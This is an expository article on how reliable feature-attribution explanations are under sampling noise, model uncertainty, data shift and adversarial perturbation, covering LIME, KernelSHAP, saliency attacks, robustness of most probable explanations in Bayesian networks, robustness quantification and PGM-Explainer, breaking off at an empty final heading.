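# How Reliable Is an Explanation under Data Shift and Attack? Bayesian and Graphical-Model Approaches

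## What an attribution is and what can make it unreliable

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model. They take the model and one input and return a score for each feature of that input, such as a value in a table row, a pixel in an image, or a word in a text. The score estimates how much the feature contributed to the output. A doctor might use these scores to see which part of a tissue image led a classifier to predict cancer, and a lender might use them to tell an applicant why a credit model rated the loan as risky.

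The scores are not always reliable, because they can change when someone reruns the method, retrains the model, applies it to a new kind of data or alters the input on purpose. Researchers can measure these changes, and sometimes bound them, using Bayesian inference, which represents uncertainty by probability distributions, and probabilistic graphical models, which represent the dependence between variables as a graph.

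In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write the model as a function $f$ that turns an input $x$ with $d$ features into one number, such as the score for a class. An attribution is a vector $\phi(f,x)$ with one entry per feature. Most methods aim to be additive, meaning that the entries sum to the difference between the output at $x$ and the output at a baseline, which is a reference input such as an all-black image or the average of the training data.

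### Three ways to compute an attribution

The cheapest approach uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes. A map of gradient sizes over an image is a saliency map. Gradients fail where the function is flat. Sarpong and Commey give the example $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$ at $x=1$: the output has risen by about 0.993 from its value at zero, yet the gradient is only 0.034. Integrated gradients, a popular repair, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance travelled, which recovers the full 0.993. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead starts from the output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, give the rule as

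$$r_j=\sum_k \frac{a_j\theta_{jk}}{\epsilon+\sum_{j'}a_{j'}\theta_{j'k}}\,r_k ,$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $\theta_{jk}$ is the weight from $j$ to neuron $k$ in the next layer, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Each neuron hands its relevance down in proportion to what the neurons below contributed to it.

Occlusion replaces a feature, or a patch of an image, with a reference value and records how far the output falls. It needs no access to the network's internals. The altered input may be unlike anything in the training data, so the fall may partly reflect how the model behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

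A local surrogate is a simple model, usually linear, that imitates the complex model near one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known version, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME switches random subsets of features off, queries the model on each altered input $z$, and fits a linear model $g$ to the answers by weighted least squares:

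$$\arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

Here $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros that records which features are on, $D$ is a distance, $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood, and $\Omega$ limits how many features $g$ may use. The coefficients of $g$ are the attribution.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, kept the regression and changed the weights. Their KernelSHAP drops the penalty $\Omega$ and uses

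$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)},$$

where $M$ is the number of features and $|z'|$ the number switched on. The weight is infinite when all features are on or all are off, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly at those two points. With these weights the coefficients equal Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players: each feature receives the average of what it adds over every order in which the features could join. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive attribution satisfies three conditions they considered desirable, among them that the scores add up to the output. An exact answer requires all $2^M$ combinations of features, so in practice KernelSHAP samples some of them.

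### A worked example

A hypothetical credit model has two yes-or-no features, high debt ($a$) and a missed payment ($b$), and gives a risk score of $f(a,b)=2a+b+4ab$. An applicant with neither problem scores 0, one with high debt alone 2, one with a missed payment alone 1, and one with both 7. We want to explain the score of the applicant with both, using an applicant with neither as the baseline.

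Under occlusion, removing the debt lowers the score from 7 to 1, so the debt's attribution is 6. Removing only the missed payment lowers the score to 2, so its attribution is 5. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives the same two attributions. They add up to 11, more than the score of 7, because each attribution includes the full joint term of 4.

For KernelSHAP, both single-feature combinations have weight ½, and the infinite weights require $\phi_a+\phi_b=7$. Minimising $\tfrac12(2-\phi_a)^2+\tfrac12(1-\phi_b)^2$ under that constraint gives $\phi_a=4$ and $\phi_b=3$. The Shapley rule gives the same values. Debt, for example, adds 2 if it joins first and 6 if it joins second, so its average is 4.

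LIME's scores depend on the neighbourhood it uses. Suppose each switched-off feature multiplies a combination's weight by $\varepsilon$. Weighted least squares over all four combinations then gives $\phi_a=2+4/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\phi_b=1+4/(1+\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$, the scores are 4.67 and 3.67.

| Method | High debt | Missed payment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 6 | 5 | 11 |
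| Occlusion | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| KernelSHAP | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| LIME, $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$ | 4.67 | 3.67 | 8.33 |

The methods disagree here because they define "contribution" differently, not because of randomness or a mistake in any of them. Such disagreement is common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

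### Four sources of change

Even after a user has settled on one method and its settings, the attribution can move for four different reasons.

The explainer's random sampling is the easiest source of unreliability to see. Suppose LIME draws only three combinations: both features on, both off, and only one on. If the one left on is the missed payment, the fitted scores are 6 for debt and 1 for the missed payment. If it is debt, they are 2 and 5, and the ranking reverses. Drawing more samples removes the problem. Ribeiro and colleagues thought LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, because distant samples receive little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2019) tested this by running LIME 100 times on the same input and recording the top features each time. On synthetic data, different runs could select different features. On a model that imitated COMPAS,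 a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, 50 runs selected nearly the same five features each time.

Uncertainty about the model's weights can also make an attribution unreliable. If nearly every applicant in the training data had both problems or neither, we could not tell from the data whether the model above or a purely additive one, $5a+2b$, was correct. Both models give this applicant a score of 7, but KernelSHAP assigns debt 4 under the interaction model and 5 under the additive model. Extra sampling would not reveal this discrepancy. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) notes that LIME and SHAP scores often do not reflect how uncertain the model is about the case being explained.

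Data shift, a difference between the training data and the data in use, can change an attribution by changing the reference population. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and the average. If 20% of applicants have high debt, the additive model's score for debt is 5 × (1 − 0.2) = 4. If a recession raises the share to 60% and the lender updates the reference data, the score falls to 2, although the applicant and the model are the same. Shift also brings inputs from regions with few training examples, where the model's gradients are largely extrapolation. *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes this as a critical gap in the robustness of visual explanations.

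An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to alter the prediction, the explanation or the reported uncertainty. Testing with random noise shows how an attribution behaves on average, whereas an attacker searches for the worst case.

An error bar reflects only the sources of variation included in its calculation. In the credit example, KernelSHAP can use all four combinations, so its sampling error for debt is zero and the interval around 4 has no width. The additive model, which fits the training data equally well, gives 5. An interval from 4 to 5 would cover both models, but the shift in the reference population would still move the score to 2, outside that interval. Similarly, at several points in Zhang and colleagues' synthetic data, LIME most often selected the features the model used to divide up the data as a whole, rather than those that mattered locally.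 Agreement between runs would have made the wrong features look reliable. At one of these points, shrinking the neighbourhood tenfold led LIME to select the right features.

### Early demonstrations

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017, published at AAAI in 2019), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed that an attacker can change an explanation without changing the prediction. They searched for a perturbation that altered the attribution map as much as possible while keeping the predicted label and limiting the change to any pixel. They tested the attack on 512 correctly classified photographs from the standard ImageNet collection, using simple gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method related to LRP. In one case the attack moved the map's focus from a trailer truck to the cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three to attack, but its maps could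 still be changed.

Randomly moving each pixel up or down by 8 intensity levels also changed the maps, leaving on average less than 30% overlap between the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after. The maps looked more alike than this overlap suggests, because the random noise, unlike the targeted attacks, did not substantially change their overall shape.

A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the gradient by roughly $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. In a linear model $H$ is zero, so the attribution cannot change, but large inputs to a nonlinear model are vulnerable because an attacker can align thousands of tiny pixel changes so that their effects add up. Ghorbani and colleagues stressed that the saliency map is still correct at both the original and the perturbed input. It measures the network's local sensitivity, which differs between the two, so the fragility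 comes from the network. Work on less noisy attributions meets the same limit. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) introduces a setting that damps one component of attribution noise, but the bound on the component that comes from the model's own response does not depend on that setting.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) showed in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* that attributions can differ without an attack, even when predictions stay the same. They trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then built a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, adjusting the first-layer biases to cancel the shift. Both networks had the same weights, gradients and predictions. Raw gradients gave identical maps for the two networks, but gradient × input, LRP and integrated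 gradients with an all-zero baseline gave different ones.

In the credit example, we can recode high debt in the additive model as 0 for yes and −1 for no, and add 5 to the constant. Every prediction stays the same, but gradient × input for the applicant's debt drops from 5 to 0.

Integrated gradients passed the test when the baseline was a black image, which shifts along with the data. The same version failed when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered pattern instead of a constant shade. Sarpong and Commey argue that a different baseline should give a different answer, because the baseline defines the comparison. In their view, the mistake is to leave the baseline unstated or to present the result as the only correct one. This is a fair defence of the methods, but it does little to protect a user who does not know that a preprocessing step has changed what zero means.

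### Stability and faithfulness

Stability is how little an attribution changes when the input, the model or the random seed changes slightly. Faithfulness is how well the attribution reflects what the model relies on. A method that returned the same map for every input would be perfectly stable but useless, as *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) points out. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, has a similar problem, because its map stays much the same after a researcher replaces the network's weights with random numbers.

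Faithfulness and stability sometimes conflict. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* proves that no explanation that tracks a model locally can also be stable where the model's output jumps. The conflict is weaker away from such points. Sarpong and Commey cite results showing that averaging an attribution over nearby inputs makes it more stable and, under certain conditions, no less faithful.

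Stability scores differ in which sources of variation they measure. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) defines stability broadly, as how similar explanations remain when the input, the training data or the model's settings change. But it computes stability as the average correlation among ten runs of one explainer on one input, so the score measures only sampling noise.

Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody has the correct attribution to compare against. One common score, infidelity, subtracts a random perturbation $I$ from the input and compares the change that the attribution predicts with the change that occurs:

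$$\mathbb{E}_I\big(I^{\top}\phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2 .$$

The result depends on which perturbations the evaluator picks, and different criteria can rank the same methods differently. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that evaluators must justify their criterion by the explanation's form, governing rules and purpose. Its case study is a procedure from Wells Fargo researchers for choosing the reasons given in adverse action notices, which tell people why a lender turned them down.

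### Posteriors and Bayesian neural networks

Bayesian inference handles uncertainty about a model by giving each candidate a probability. Let $w$ stand for the unknown weights and $\mathcal{D}$ for the data. Bayes' rule is

$$p(w\mid\mathcal{D})=\frac{p(w)\,p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)}{p(\mathcal{D})} .$$

The prior $p(w)$ expresses what one believed about the weights before seeing the data, and the likelihood $p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)$ is the probability of the data under those weights. Combining the two gives the posterior.

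Suppose the lender initially considers the interaction model and the additive model equally likely, then observes an applicant with high debt and no missed payment, whose measured risk is 3. The interaction model predicts 2 and the additive model predicts 5. If measurements scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 1, the observation is about 4.5 times as likely under the interaction model as under the additive model, so the interaction model's probability rises from 50% to 82%. The KernelSHAP score for debt in the original applicant is then 4 with probability 0.82 and 5 with probability 0.18. This spread of attributions over plausible models is called an explanation distribution.

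Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about which model is right, which more data could reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty is scatter in the measurements, which more data of the same kind would not reduce. A 95% credible interval contains the unknown quantity with 95% posterior probability, given the prior and the likelihood. If data shift brings new cases from a process that the likelihood does not describe, the 95% no longer has that meaning. The meaning of an interval also depends on which quantity is unknown. In BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, Bayesian versions of the two surrogates, the intervals are for the surrogate's scores for one fixed model.

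A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed setting. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a large network. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, review the usual substitutes:

- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses gradients to move through the space of possible weights and collects samples that converge on the true posterior. For modern networks the cost is usually prohibitive.
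- Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions, often independent Gaussians, and finds the member closest to the posterior. It tends to settle on one cluster of good solutions and to understate the uncertainty.
- The Laplace approximation trains the network in the ordinary way and fits a Gaussian around the solution, with a width that depends on the curvature there. It also covers only one cluster.
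- Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units at prediction time and repeats the prediction many times. It costs little and can be overconfident.
- A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. Whether this counts as Bayesian is open to debate, but Bayesian methods often struggle to beat it.

Arbel and colleagues expect BNNs to become less certain on inputs far from the training data, and they call protection against adversarial inputs an intuitive benefit. Both claims are about predictions, and experiments are needed to find out whether they also hold for attributions.

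### Bayesian networks and a second meaning of "explanation"

A Bayesian network is a directed graph of variables, each with a table of conditional probabilities. Together, the tables define a single joint distribution. Despite the similar name, it is not a neural network. A minimal example has two variables and one arrow, from "fault" to "alarm". A machine has a fault with probability 0.01. The alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if there is a fault and 0.05 if there is none. Multiplying along the arrow gives the probability of each combination, such as 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 for a fault with an alarm and 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495 for an alarm without a fault.

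When the alarm sounds, two different things could count as an explanation. An attribution gives each input a score. The alarm raised the probability of a fault from 0.01 to about 0.15, so its score is 0.14. The most probable explanation (MPE) is the most likely full state of the world given the evidence, which here is a false alarm, with a probability of about 0.85. The MPE is a single configuration without scores, so small changes to the probability tables may have no effect on it and then suddenly change it. In this example, it changes from "no fault" to "fault" once the underlying fault rate passes about 5.3%.

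## Most probable explanations in Bayesian networks: how much change they survive

In the alarm example, the MPE switched from "no fault" to "fault" once the underlying fault rate passed 5.3%. In *On the Robustness of Most Probable Explanations*, Chan and Darwiche (2012) gave a general method, first presented in 2006, for finding such switching points. It calculates how far one parameter of a Bayesian network, meaning one entry in a conditional probability table, can move before the MPE changes. This matters because engineers usually estimate these entries from limited data or ask experts to guess them, and because the true values can drift after the network goes into use.

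### Deriving the switching point

Let $\theta$ be the probability that a variable $X$ takes the value $x$ when its parents in the graph take the values $u$. The probability of a full assignment is a product with one entry from each table. An assignment that contains both $x$ and $u$ therefore has $\theta$ as a factor exactly once, and its probability is $\theta$ times a coefficient that does not depend on $\theta$. Changing $\theta$ scales all these assignments equally, so the likeliest among them stays the likeliest. Call its coefficient $r$. Every other assignment has a probability that does not involve $\theta$ at all. Call the largest of these $k$. The probability of the MPE is then

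$$\max(r\theta,\ k),$$

and the MPE contains $x$ and $u$ as long as $\theta>k/r$. There is only one switching point.

This derivation changes $\theta$ alone, but the probabilities of $X$'s values must sum to one. If $X$ has two values, lowering $\theta$ raises the probability of the other value, $1-\theta$. The assignments that contain $u$ and the other value need their own coefficient, $r'$, and $k$ now covers only assignments in which the parents take values other than $u$. An MPE that contains $x$ and $u$ survives while

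$$r\theta\ge r'(1-\theta)\quad\text{and}\quad r\theta\ge k .$$

A variable with more values adds one inequality for each extra value.

### A network with two variables

Chan and Darwiche illustrate the conditions with a network of two yes-or-no variables and an arrow from $A$ to $B$. Its parameters are $P(a)=0.5$, $P(\bar b\mid a)=0.8$ and $P(b\mid\bar a)=0.6$, where a bar means "not". With no evidence, the MPE is $(a,\bar b)$, with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

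The MPE survives a fall in $P(\bar b\mid a)$ from 0.8 to 0.6. Here $r$ and $r'$ both equal $P(a)=0.5$. The best assignment without $a$ is $(\bar a,b)$, so $k$ = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The first inequality requires $P(\bar b\mid a)$ to be at least 0.5, and the second, which is stricter, requires at least 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

The same method applies to a simple data shift in which $a$ becomes rarer in the population but the link between $A$ and $B$ is unchanged. The MPE stays the same as long as $0.8\,P(a)\ge 0.6\,(1-P(a))$, which means $P(a)\ge 3/7$, or about 0.43, so a fall in $P(a)$ from 0.5 to 0.4 would change it.

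| Assignment | Original | $P(\bar b\mid a)$ lowered to 0.55 | $P(a)$ lowered to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a,\ b$ | 0.10 | 0.225 | 0.08 |
| $a,\ \bar b$ | **0.40** | 0.275 | 0.32 |
| $\bar a,\ b$ | 0.30 | **0.30** | **0.36** |
| $\bar a,\ \bar b$ | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

In both cases the new MPE differs from the old one in both variables. If nobody updates the tables after the shift, the network will keep returning $(a,\bar b)$, which is no longer the most probable state.

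We can use a posterior distribution to estimate how likely a parameter is to lie beyond a threshold such as 3/7. Suppose an engineer estimated $P(a)$ from 100 records, half of them with $a$, starting from a uniform prior. The posterior probability that $P(a)$ is below 3/7 is then about 7%. With 1,000 records, also split evenly, it is below one in 100,000. Both figures assume that new cases come from the same population as the records. If $P(a)$ in the population has shifted to 0.4, the engineer's explanation is wrong, and the larger sample makes the engineer more confident in it.

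### Computing all the thresholds at once

A real network can have thousands of parameters, and recomputing the MPE for many values of each would be slow. Chan and Darwiche instead find every coefficient in two passes through an arithmetic circuit, a diagram of additions and multiplications that computes probabilities from the table entries. Replacing each addition with a maximum turns it into a circuit for the MPE. For the network above, the circuit computes

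$$\max\Big\{\lambda_a\theta_a\max(\lambda_b\theta_{b\mid a},\,\lambda_{\bar b}\theta_{\bar b\mid a}),\ \ \lambda_{\bar a}\theta_{\bar a}\max(\lambda_b\theta_{b\mid\bar a},\,\lambda_{\bar b}\theta_{\bar b\mid\bar a})\Big\}.$$

Each $\theta$ is a table entry. Each $\lambda$ is an evidence indicator, which is 0 if the evidence rules out the corresponding value and 1 otherwise.

The first pass runs from the inputs up to the root and gives the probability of the MPE. The second runs back down and gives each node a coefficient, starting with 1 at the root. A maximum node passes its coefficient unchanged to each of its inputs. A multiplication node passes each input the node's coefficient times the values of the other inputs. If several routes lead to the same node, the node keeps the largest coefficient. For $\theta_{\bar b\mid a}$, for example, the pass starts at 1 and multiplies by $P(a)$, which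 gives 0.5, the $r$ used above. Each value of $k$ is the largest product of a coefficient and its parameter among the assignments with different parent values, so it needs no separate search.

Computing the thresholds takes $O(n\exp(w))$ time and memory, where $n$ is the number of variables and $w$ is the treewidth, a measure of how far the graph is from being a tree. Exact methods for finding the MPE itself also take time exponential in the treewidth, so the thresholds add little computation. In a densely connected graph, both calculations can become infeasible.

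### Debugging a car diagnosis

Chan and Darwiche applied the algorithm to a network for diagnosing cars. The dashboard and lights tests came out positive and the engine test negative, yet in the MPE every component was working. They considered this counterintuitive, since a failed engine test should point at least to a broken engine, and looked for parameter changes that would alter the result. The algorithm found nine, of which they judged three sensible:

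- lowering the probability that the ignition works from 0.9925 to at most 0.9133
- lowering the probability that the engine works, given a working battery and ignition, from 0.97 to at most 0.9108
- lowering the engine test's false-negative rate, the chance that a working engine fails it, from 0.09 to at most 0.0285

The first change gives an MPE in which both the ignition and the engine have failed, while each of the other two changes gives an MPE in which only the engine has failed.

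The original answer also makes sense given these numbers. With a good battery and ignition, a working engine that fails its test has a probability of 0.97 × 0.09, or about 8.7%. A broken engine has a probability of 3%, whatever its test result. The MPE includes the false alarm for the same reason as in the machine example. The algorithm can find the changes that would reverse the explanation, but an engineer still has to decide whether the parameters or the engineer's own expectations are wrong.

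### When the evidence changes

The downward pass also gives each evidence indicator a coefficient, which we can use to see what would happen if one observation were different. Suppose we observe $a$ in the two-variable network. The MPE is still $(a,\bar b)$, with probability 0.4. The coefficient of $\lambda_{\bar a}$ is 0.3, which is the probability the best assignment would have if we had observed $\bar a$ instead. Because 0.4 is larger than 0.3, the MPE would stay the same if we deleted the observation.

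One run covers every change to a single observation, including a false reading from a faulty sensor or an attacker, but not changes to several observations at once. In related work, *Relevance for Robust Bayesian Network MAP-Explanations*, Renooij (2022) studies how to find the unobserved intermediate variables that matter to the result, and suggests using them to tell users how robust that result is.

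### Probabilities change smoothly and explanations do not

Most earlier work on sensitivity had asked how far a probability moves, rather than when an explanation switches. In *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (2011), Chan and Darwiche proved a bound that holds for any Bayesian network. If someone changes a parameter of a two-valued variable $X$, then for any event $y$ and evidence $e$

$$\big|\ln O'(y\mid e)-\ln O(y\mid e)\big|\ \le\ \big|\ln O'(x\mid u)-\ln O(x\mid u)\big| ,$$

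where $O$ is the odds, $p/(1-p)$, before the change and $O'$ the odds after it. The log-odds of an answer can never move further than the log-odds of the parameter.

One example is a network about a fire alarm. Given a report that people have left a building, and no smoke, the probability that someone tampered with the alarm is 0.50. Raising the prior probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.036 raises this posterior probability to 0.65. The prior rises by only 0.016 and the posterior by 0.15, but the odds of both rise by the same factor, about 1.86. The bound also limits how much other probabilities change. The probability of a fire was 0.029, and the bound guarantees that it stays between 0.016 and 0.053. Its exact new value is 0.021.

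The MPE has no such bound. In the two-variable network, lowering $P(\bar b\mid a)$ from 0.61 to 0.59 changes the MPE from $(a,\bar b)$ to $(\bar a,b)$, although $P(\bar b)$ falls only from 0.505 to 0.495 and $P(a)$ stays at 0.5. A much larger fall, from 0.80 to 0.61, leaves the MPE unchanged. An unchanged MPE is therefore weak evidence that the underlying probabilities are stable, and a changed one does not show that they have moved much. Reporting the runner-up and its probability alongside the MPE would reveal both cases.

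### Changing many parameters together

The basic analysis changes one parameter at a time, adjusting the others in its distribution so that they still sum to one, but real errors rarely occur one at a time. In *Global Sensitivity Analysis for MAP Inference in Graphical Models*, De Bock, de Campos and Antonucci give a network with three parameters in which this matters. The MPE stays the same if any one or two of the parameters change by up to 0.06. If all three change by 0.06 in the worst directions, another explanation becomes more probable, at 0.4386 to 0.4116. The limit for changing all three together is 0.05.

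The algorithm finds exactly how much change the MPE can survive. For each table, it computes the largest ratio the allowed changes permit between the entry a rival assignment uses and the entry the current MPE uses. It multiplies these ratios across the tables and searches for the rival with the largest product. If that product is below one, no allowed combination of changes can alter the MPE. The search takes about as much computation as finding the MPE once for each variable. Repeating it with larger and smaller changes gives the critical size at which the MPE can change.

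One way to define the size of a change is ε-contamination, which replaces a fraction ε of each probability distribution with an arbitrary distribution. In the two-variable network, if only one distribution changes, the MPE survives contamination of 25% for $B$ given $a$, 50% for $B$ given $\bar a$, or 14% for $A$. If all three can change together, it survives only about 7.8%.

Analyzing parameters one at a time can also mislead people about which ones matter. Chan and Darwiche (2012), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, returned to the fire alarm example and tried to lower the probability of tampering, given smoke and people leaving, from 2.87% to 1%. Changing several entries in the alarm's own table together could achieve this, but no single change could, so a one-at-a-time analysis would wrongly suggest that the table is irrelevant. In a larger network about COVID measures,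 *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) compared one-at-a-time scores with scores computed by varying 55 parameters together. The rank correlation was only about 0.5, and the one-at-a-time scores appeared to overstate the importance of most parameters.

All these methods assume that the arrows are right. Suppose an engineer leaves out the arrow from $A$ to $B$ and estimates the tables from the same population. The network then has $P(a)=0.5$ and $P(\bar b)=0.6$, so $(a,\bar b)$ and $(\bar a,\bar b)$ tie at 0.3, although their true probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2. No threshold calculated within the smaller network would reveal the missing arrow. The problem is more serious when researchers learn a Bayesian network from data to explain another model, because they have to estimate the arrows too.

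### From explanations to the reliability of predictions

A Bayesian network can serve as a classifier, with the features as evidence and the class as the only unknown. The MPE is then the predicted class, and the critical size of change becomes a reliability score for each prediction. De Bock and colleagues tested this on 18 public data sets and found that predictions with a larger critical size of change were more often correct.

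Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, named the approach and contrasted it with uncertainty quantification, which tries to estimate how uncertain a prediction is. Robustness quantification measures how wrong the model could be before the prediction changes, without estimating how wrong it is. The difference matters most under data shift, because nobody can measure how far a new population is from the training population without labelled data from the new one.

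*Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, March 2026) compared the two approaches on 14 public data sets of 148 to 3,000 records. The two classifiers were naive Bayes, which is a Bayesian network whose only arrows run from the class to each feature, and generative forests, which are a probabilistic relative of random forests. One robustness score was based on contaminating the whole joint distribution, and the other, the local score, on contaminating the model's individual parameters. The six uncertainty scores included the probability of the predicted class, the entropy of the class probabilities, and the disagreement among ten classifiers trained on resampled data.

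To judge a score, they discarded the predictions it rated least reliable, a few at a time, and recorded the accuracy of the rest. The average of these accuracies over all rejection rates measures how well the score ranks mistakes as less reliable than correct predictions. With full training data and no added shift, the local robustness score had the highest average on 6 of the 14 data sets for naive Bayes and 7 for generative forests. The best uncertainty scores had the highest average on 3 for naive Bayes and 4 for generative forests.

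They then made the task harder for naive Bayes by training on only 50 records and replacing each feature value in the training data with a wrong one 20% of the time. The local score now won on 9 data sets. On the student performance data set, which they examined most closely, the local score's advantage grew as the training set shrank and, more clearly, as the noise increased.

The advantage varied widely under shift, from 3.4 percentage points better than the best uncertainty score to 4.2 points worse on a set of heart scans. The shift was also artificial, consisting of random errors spread evenly over all features. Such errors may not resemble the difference between two hospitals, and results under them are weak evidence about an attacker who picks the errors. Detavernier and De Bock recommend combining the two approaches. A weighted average of the two rankings often matched or beat both,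 although for generative forests the learned weights were mostly 0 or 1, a possible sign of overfitting.

The method's main practical advantage may be that it does not require retraining the classifier. Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, extended it in September to other definitions of a small change and tested it on 11 data sets. With generative forests and 90% of predictions rejected, the remaining predictions had an average accuracy of 90.2% to 90.5% using the three robustness scores, compared with about 81% using scores based on a single model's class probabilities. The best uncertainty score reached 91.7% but requires retraining the classifier on resampled data. The experiments did not include data shift. Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, extend the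 method to classifiers that model only the probability of the class given the features.

These results cover only predictions, and a robust prediction can have a fragile attribution. For example, suppose a naive Bayes classifier has two equally common classes and two features. The first feature's value has probability 0.8 under the predicted class and 0.2 under the other, and the second's has 0.7 and 0.2. If we score each feature by the ratio of its two probabilities, the first gets 4 and the second 3.5, and the odds in favour of the predicted class are 14 to 1. Under 10% contamination of every table, those odds never fall below 4.7 to 1, so the prediction cannot change. But the first feature's score can fall to 2.6 while the second's rises to 4.1, which reverses their ranking. A guarantee for the attribution has to bound the scores, as randomized smoothing does for changes to the input.

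## PGM-Explainer: a Bayesian network as the explanation of a graph neural network

A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph whose nodes, such as the atoms of a molecule or the accounts on a trading site, have numerical features. It repeatedly updates each node's numbers by combining them with those of its neighbours. It then uses the final numbers to classify each node, or pools them to classify the whole graph (Hua, Luan and colleagues, 2022, *Graph Neural Networks Intersect Probabilistic Graphical Models*).

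Most early GNN explainers gave each node or edge a separate score. Vu and Thai (2020), in *PGM-Explainer*, argued that separate scores suit GNNs badly because a neighbour may matter only when another neighbour is in a certain state. Their surrogate for the GNN is a Bayesian network, which can express such dependence. PGM-Explainer has to learn both the network's arrows and its probability tables from the GNN's outputs on altered inputs.

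### From a prediction to a network

PGM-Explainer first makes many altered copies of the input graph. In each copy, it selects each node with probability $p$ and replaces the selected nodes' features with the average over all nodes. A GNN with three layers can only use information from up to three steps away, so to explain one node's class, the method ignores everything further out. It runs the GNN on each copy and records which nodes were altered and whether the prediction changed. If the GNN classifies nodes rather than whole graphs, the method also records whether each node's own prediction changed. Vu and Thai used between 400 and 4,000 copies per explanation.

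The next step discards every node outside the Markov blanket of the target, which is the prediction we want to explain. The blanket is the smallest set of variables such that, once we know their values, no other variable changes the target's probability. It therefore suffices for an explanation, because it contains all the statistical information about the target in the recorded variables.

In a Bayesian network, a variable's blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Suppose a power surge can also set off the alarm from the earlier example. Once the alarm has sounded, learning that a surge occurred makes a fault less likely, so the surge, as the alarm's other parent, is in the blanket of "fault" even though no arrow connects the two.

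Finding the exact blanket requires tests that hold other variables fixed, and the number of these tests grows exponentially. PGM-Explainer instead tests variables in pairs. It collects every variable that depends on the target, then every variable that depends on one of those. Vu and Thai proved that this set contains the blanket if there is a perfect map, a Bayesian network with exactly the same independences as the data. To keep the explanation short, the program then keeps only the variables most strongly related to the target. The proof does not cover this last step, which can remove part of the blanket.

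Finally, PGM-Explainer searches for the network $\mathcal{B}$ with the highest Bayesian information criterion (BIC),

$$\mathrm{BIC}(\mathcal{B})=\ell(\mathcal{B})-\frac{\ln n}{2}\,\dim(\mathcal{B}),$$

where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of the records under the best-fitting tables, $n$ is the number of copies and $\dim$ is the number of free parameters. An extra arrow has to improve the fit by more than the penalty for its parameters.

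### A worked example with three nodes

In this example, we want to explain the GNN's prediction for node T in the three-node chain C–B–T. To keep the table small, we record only whether each node's prediction changed. The counts are invented and represent 800 perturbed copies of the chain.

| Prediction for C | Prediction for B | Copies | Copies in which T changed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| changed | changed | 300 | 240 | 80% |
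| changed | unchanged | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| unchanged | changed | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| unchanged | unchanged | 300 | 30 | 10% |

T changed in 62.5% of the copies in which C changed and in 27.5% of the others, so a pairwise test keeps C as well as B. But once we know whether B changed, C gives no further information about T, so the Markov blanket of T is B alone. Scoring the networks by BIC leads to the same result. An arrow between B and T raises the log-likelihood by about 220, for a penalty of 3.3. Adding an arrow from C to T brings a further penalty of 6.7 and doesn't raise the log-likelihood. The fitted network is a chain in which the probability that T changes is either 80% or 10%, depending on B.

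The arrows in this chain do not show cause and effect. C → B → T, C ← B ← T and C ← B → T all imply the same independences and have the same BIC, so the records give no basis for choosing between them. Vu and Thai offer an option to forbid arrows leading out of the target, which makes the explanation easier to read because the blanket is then just the target's parents. In one of their examples, the option reversed one arrow and added two.

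### What the conditional probabilities mean

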